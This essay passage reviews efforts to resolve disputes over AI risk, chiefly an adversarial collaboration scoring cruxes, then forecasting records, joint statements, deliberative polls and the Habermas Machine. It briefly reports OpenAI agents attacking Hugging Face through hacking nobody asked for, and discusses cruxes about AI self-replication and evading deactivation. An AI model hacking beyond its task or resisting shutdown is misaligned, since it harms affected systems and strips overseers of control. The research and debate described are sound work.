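The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

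### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The organizers then worked out how high each person would put the risk if it didn't happen.

A good crux must be uncertain and important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. Either answer would change her view, so the question has a high "value of information" for her. A question about an event that would terrify her but has almost no chance of happening would have a much lower value.

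A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer. The best crux on this score was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. The table shows the median pair, under the aliases the organizers gave them.

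| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael's combined estimate of the chance that testers would find these abilities was about 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, only one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, answering the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

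Most of that comes from Yael worrying less if nothing happens. If testers did find these abilities, she and Blake would be further apart in percentage points than before. Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake, and the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the median skeptic saw only a 1% chance that testers would find these abilities.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Learning whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, or whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it, would not change the median estimate in either group. Learning whether prominent alignment researchers had become much less worried would make the median pair disagree about 10% more. This would matter a great deal to concerned participants, but most skeptics wouldn't change their estimates at all. One skeptic said of these researchers,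 "They seem to think very differently to me."

### Why so few people changed their minds

The two groups seem to have understood each other fairly well. When the organizers asked for the best arguments on both sides, each group's summary of its opponents' case closely matched what the opponents had written. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and a person can summarize an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing. But the result counts against the popular idea that one side hasn't heard the other's arguments.

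Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, as Andreessen and Yudkowsky did in their podcast interviews. The skeptics thought humanity was unlikely to die out within decades because it had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it would be extraordinary for humanity to survive alongside something more intelligent, given how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

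Many skeptics also reasoned that a long series of things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while concerned participants reasoned that a long series would have to go right for people to survive. If each of five steps has an even chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3%, which a skeptic would take as the chance of extinction and a concerned participant as the chance of survival. The arithmetic is correct either way, so they need to discuss which outcome should be the default and how far anyone can trust an argument with that many steps.

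The skeptics' low estimates also made large changes unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. Eight weeks of discussion produced arguments but very little new evidence about what AI would do.

The crux scores may be unreliable because they depend on people predicting their own reactions. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because politicians were paying attention. Participants also predicted how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. When they spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged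 from 6% to 90%.

### What the two groups agreed on

The groups were much closer about risks in the distant future than about risks this century. The organizers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in well-being. The skeptics put the chance of at least one at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The groups also gave similar forecasts of AI's abilities. The median skeptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance.

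| When AI might cause one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Much of the dispute was about timing. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. The skeptics thought AI would take much longer to master physical tasks and spread through the economy, and that people would respond to danger along the way.

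Several skeptics also objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If others agree, two people could support the same law even if their estimates differ by a factor of 25. It would help them to check for such agreement before spending another eight weeks on the estimates.

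The project failed to bring the estimates together, but it kept people with very different views working on one question for two months and identified which evidence each of them would accept. It also showed which common arguments neither side should bother with. But it was small, and the organizers had chosen people partly for being collaborative. It also covered only existential risk, so it can't show how a safety researcher and a critic of present harms would get on.

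Scholars in other fields report similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. They said the projects took more work at the start than ordinary ones but involved only minor personal conflicts. The projects usually improved understanding of the problem without producing a winner. When asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. These figures probably overstate how well such projects go, since they leave out anyone whose project broke down.

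### How the cruxes have fared

Three and a half years later, the answers to some of the questions are becoming clear from events. The table gives each group's median estimates from 2023. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they aren't always fully consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it happening (skeptics, concerned) | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe if yes, if no | Concerned group's estimate if yes, if no | By December 2026 |
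|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20%, 10% | 0.12%, 0.10% | 20%, 23.8% | Happened |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19%, 33% | 0.20%, 0.10% | 26%, 21% | About level |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 5%, 30% | 0.20%, 0.12% | 30%, 17.8% | Unclear |
| Testers find that AI can replicate and evade deactivation | 1%, 25% | 1.0%, 0.10% | 25%, 22.8% | Open |
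| Countries enforce a six-month pause in AI development | 3%, 5% | 0.09%, 0.10% | 9%, 21.8% | Hasn't happened |

The mathematical question covered the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely by 2030, though the skeptics' forecasts were closer than those of the concerned participants. But the result should hardly affect their argument about extinction. By their own account in 2023, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would be about the same with or without the proof, and the median concerned participant's would be slightly lower with it.

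AI has also caught up, or nearly caught up, with expert forecasters. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its own benchmark. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin. The margin had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

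The question about disabling an AI shows how an event can happen without settling the argument. The organizers' list of power-seeking behavior included hacking that nobody had asked for, and OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face. But the question also required developers to try to disable or destroy the system because of that behavior, and people could disagree about whether suspending the system for a week would count. The METR question is similarly unclear, because evading deactivation could mean that copies of a model restart each other or that the model breaks into guarded computing centers, which is far harder. If Blake and Yael didn't settle this in advance, they could end up arguing about the word "evade".

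### What predictions can settle

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that what the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months.

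This comparison helps answer the suspicion that the leaders were exaggerating to sell their products. They did stand to gain from high expectations, but listeners who ignored their forecasts of progress for that reason would have been less accurate. Todd had a stake in the comparison because many people had accused his 2025 article of repeating the companies' hype. He found that he had also underestimated progress. He had expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but models had passed 90% by September.

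Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, though it was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Perhaps people can predict a test score a year ahead but underestimate how much the pace will change after that. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI models reached that standard in July 2025.

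These results should make people trust forecasts of slow progress in AI's abilities less. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century. Someone can predict AI's abilities accurately and still misjudge its effects on people. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good forecasting record up to 2030 should count in a dispute about 2100. It should probably count most when the forecast and the estimate of risk rest on the same premise. For instance, the skeptics' doubts rested partly on how long new technology takes to develop, so rapid progress should worry them more than it would worry someone who doubts the risk only because they think AI will stay under control.

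Another limit of using forecasts to find cruxes is that some of them may never be checked. People can eventually find out whether testers found these abilities by 2030, but they may never learn how likely a catastrophe was if testers did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions like this one among the remaining challenges. If models become good at them, people could test hundreds of possible cruxes in an afternoon, without paying 22 participants for two months.

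A bet would be easier for Mara and Tom. They could agree on a figure for freelance cover commissions in two years and write down now what each would conclude from it. Neither would have to trust the other's motives, but Mara has rent to pay and would have to wait two years for the result.

### Statements by rivals

Opponents can also publish what they agree on. Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI becoming superhuman within a few years and perhaps killing everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will transform society over decades. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint article about their common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*.

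They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", meaning AI far more capable than today's, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. This replaces a dispute over the word "normal" with a question about when strong AGI will arrive. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody yet knew how to align it reliably, and that it shouldn't control critical systems. They wanted companies to be more transparent, and governments to be able to notice if a company was secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.

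They still disagreed about whether strong AGI was likely to arrive within a decade, and so about how urgently governments should prepare for it. Kokotajlo's side expected AI to speed up its own development, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected real organizations and experiments to slow it down. But the points they agreed on would give a legislator enough for a bill on transparency.

A list like this takes little work to produce, and readers can't easily dismiss it as one camp's propaganda. But nobody seems to have tested whether such lists change readers' minds. Conditions for writing this one were also better than in many disputes, because both sides had set out their views at length and neither was accusing the other of lying.

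Broad petitions show a weaker kind of agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. They could all sign the statement because it was short and left out how to define or enforce the ban.

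### Asking the public to deliberate

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it with each other and with experts, then survey them again. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing subjects such as immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, and each party's supporters rated the other more than ten degrees warmer on a 100-degree feeling thermometer. A year later, the participants voted differently from a control group, apparently because the weekend had made them more interested in politics.

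Polls on AI have been less ambitious. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University polled about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like people or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. This helps a company design a chatbot. But Meta chose to ask how chatbots should behave, and a critic of the company might have preferred to ask who should own them.

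Citizens' assemblies go further by asking people to write recommendations. In Belgium, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends in 2024 discussing AI. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. These 11 people asked for a global body to govern AI that would include ordinary citizens, and for training to help people whose work was changing. The group was too small to represent the country, but its members evidently didn't feel they had to choose between jobs and the future risks on the summit's agenda.

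Such panels are expensive and reach few people directly, so their influence depends on who has to consider their conclusions. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people and brought about 450 of them together online to discuss false information on the internet. A few months later, the legislature passed a law that made online platforms check who was paying for advertisements, partly in response to scams that used fake videos of celebrities. The British panel had no comparable way to influence legislation.

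### A machine that drafts the group's view

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to reduce the resources that deliberation requires. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described their "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Science* in 2024. In the experiments, about 5,700 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

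Each group member first wrote a private opinion. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the statements with the highest combined rankings. Members ranked and criticized these, and the first model revised the winning statement to address their criticisms.

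Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers got similar results with a more representative sample of 200 people. They measured opinions only around the time of the sessions, so it is unknown how long the change lasted.

Mara and Tom might still get little from the machine. It doesn't check facts and, like the chat assistant in the experiment on gun laws, it doesn't keep people on the subject. It would be more useful if they had already agreed to discuss consent and pay. If the question were how to regulate AI companies, people would have good reason to ask who built the mediator. They could address this by having models from several makers draft statements, or by publishing every opinion next to the draft meant to represent it.

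### Correcting false beliefs about opponents

Telling people what the other side really thinks takes only a few minutes. In studies published in 2022, Mernyk and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated their opponents' support for political violence. Learning the true figures reduced people's own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. The correction still had some effect about a month later.

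The Strengthening Democracy Challenge, organized at Stanford University, tested 25 such methods on 32,059 Americans. The organizers chose the methods from proposals by researchers and campaigners, and each took no more than eight minutes online. Nearly all reduced hostility toward the other party, the best by about ten points on a 100-point scale. One of the most effective was a beer commercial in which strangers with opposing views build a bar together and then talk over a drink. Only six methods reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring court rulings. Among the best of these was correcting people's beliefs about how much their opponents supported such practices.

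In 2025 Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments for partisan hostility from 25 published studies. The average treatment improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the improvement faded within two weeks. Giving people several treatments at once, or repeating them later, didn't help much.

Corrections may work best when a false belief directly supports the behavior that researchers want to change. For example, a person who expects opponents to use violence may feel a need to prepare for it. Similarly, if a survey found that most users of image generators support paying artists, telling illustrators so could make them more willing to negotiate, while a friendly video might only change how they feel. If the survey found that most users don't support paying artists, sharing that result wouldn't help.

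### Cost, scale and results

| Method | Cost | People reached | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | Weeks of paid, moderated work | 22 | Knowledge of where the sides differ, but hardly any estimates | Not measured |
| Scored forecasts | Little work, but months or years of waiting | Anyone who follows the results | Evidence of who was right about AI's abilities | The record is permanent |
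| Joint statement | A few authors' time | The statement's readers | A public list of agreed points | Effect on readers untested |
| Deliberative weekend | Travel, briefings and moderators | Hundreds | Policy opinions, feelings and interest in politics | Some effects at one year |
| Habermas Machine | An online session | Thousands, in small groups | Agreement within groups | Unknown |
| Corrections and friendly videos | A few minutes | Tens of thousands | Hostility, and sometimes support for violence | Mostly weeks |

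The methods that need few resources mainly change feelings, while those that need more produce better information about the disagreement. It would therefore make sense to first survey the two sides to find out whether they really disagree, and save an adversarial collaboration for a question on which they do. Governments could then take the experts' list of cruxes to a citizens' assembly, which would decide how much risk to accept. That is partly a question of values, and the experts have no special claim to answer it.

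### When one side has more power

All these methods assume that both sides will gain from understanding each other. In a 2001 essay, the political theorist Iris Marion Young imagined an activist who refuses to deliberate with powerful institutions. The activist argues that these institutions decide who is invited and which options can be discussed, and that taking part makes the result look fairer than it is. Young took this challenge seriously and thought that a democracy needs both protest and deliberation.

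The objection clearly applies to Mara, who may need a lawyer more than a better conversation. A company that trained a program on her drawings could understand her perfectly and still not want to pay. To bargain with it, she needs leverage, such as a new law or an agreement among illustrators to withhold their work.

Some tools of dialogue remain useful in bargaining. Each side still has to know what the other wants most, and a joint forecast of lost commissions could help them agree on a price. But a company with nothing to lose can use talks to delay, so the weaker side may need to set a deadline. Adversarial collaboration suits disputes in which both sides want to know the answer, and is poorly suited to dealing with an opponent who already knows it and profits from ignoring it.

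Hollywood's screenwriters chose to bargain, and went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting contract, studios can't make writers use AI, and must tell them when material they receive was made with it. AI-generated text also doesn't count as "literary material", the contract's term for what writers are paid and credited for. The two sides were arguing about a definition, but this one determined who got paid, and the writers had enough power to get theirs into the contract.
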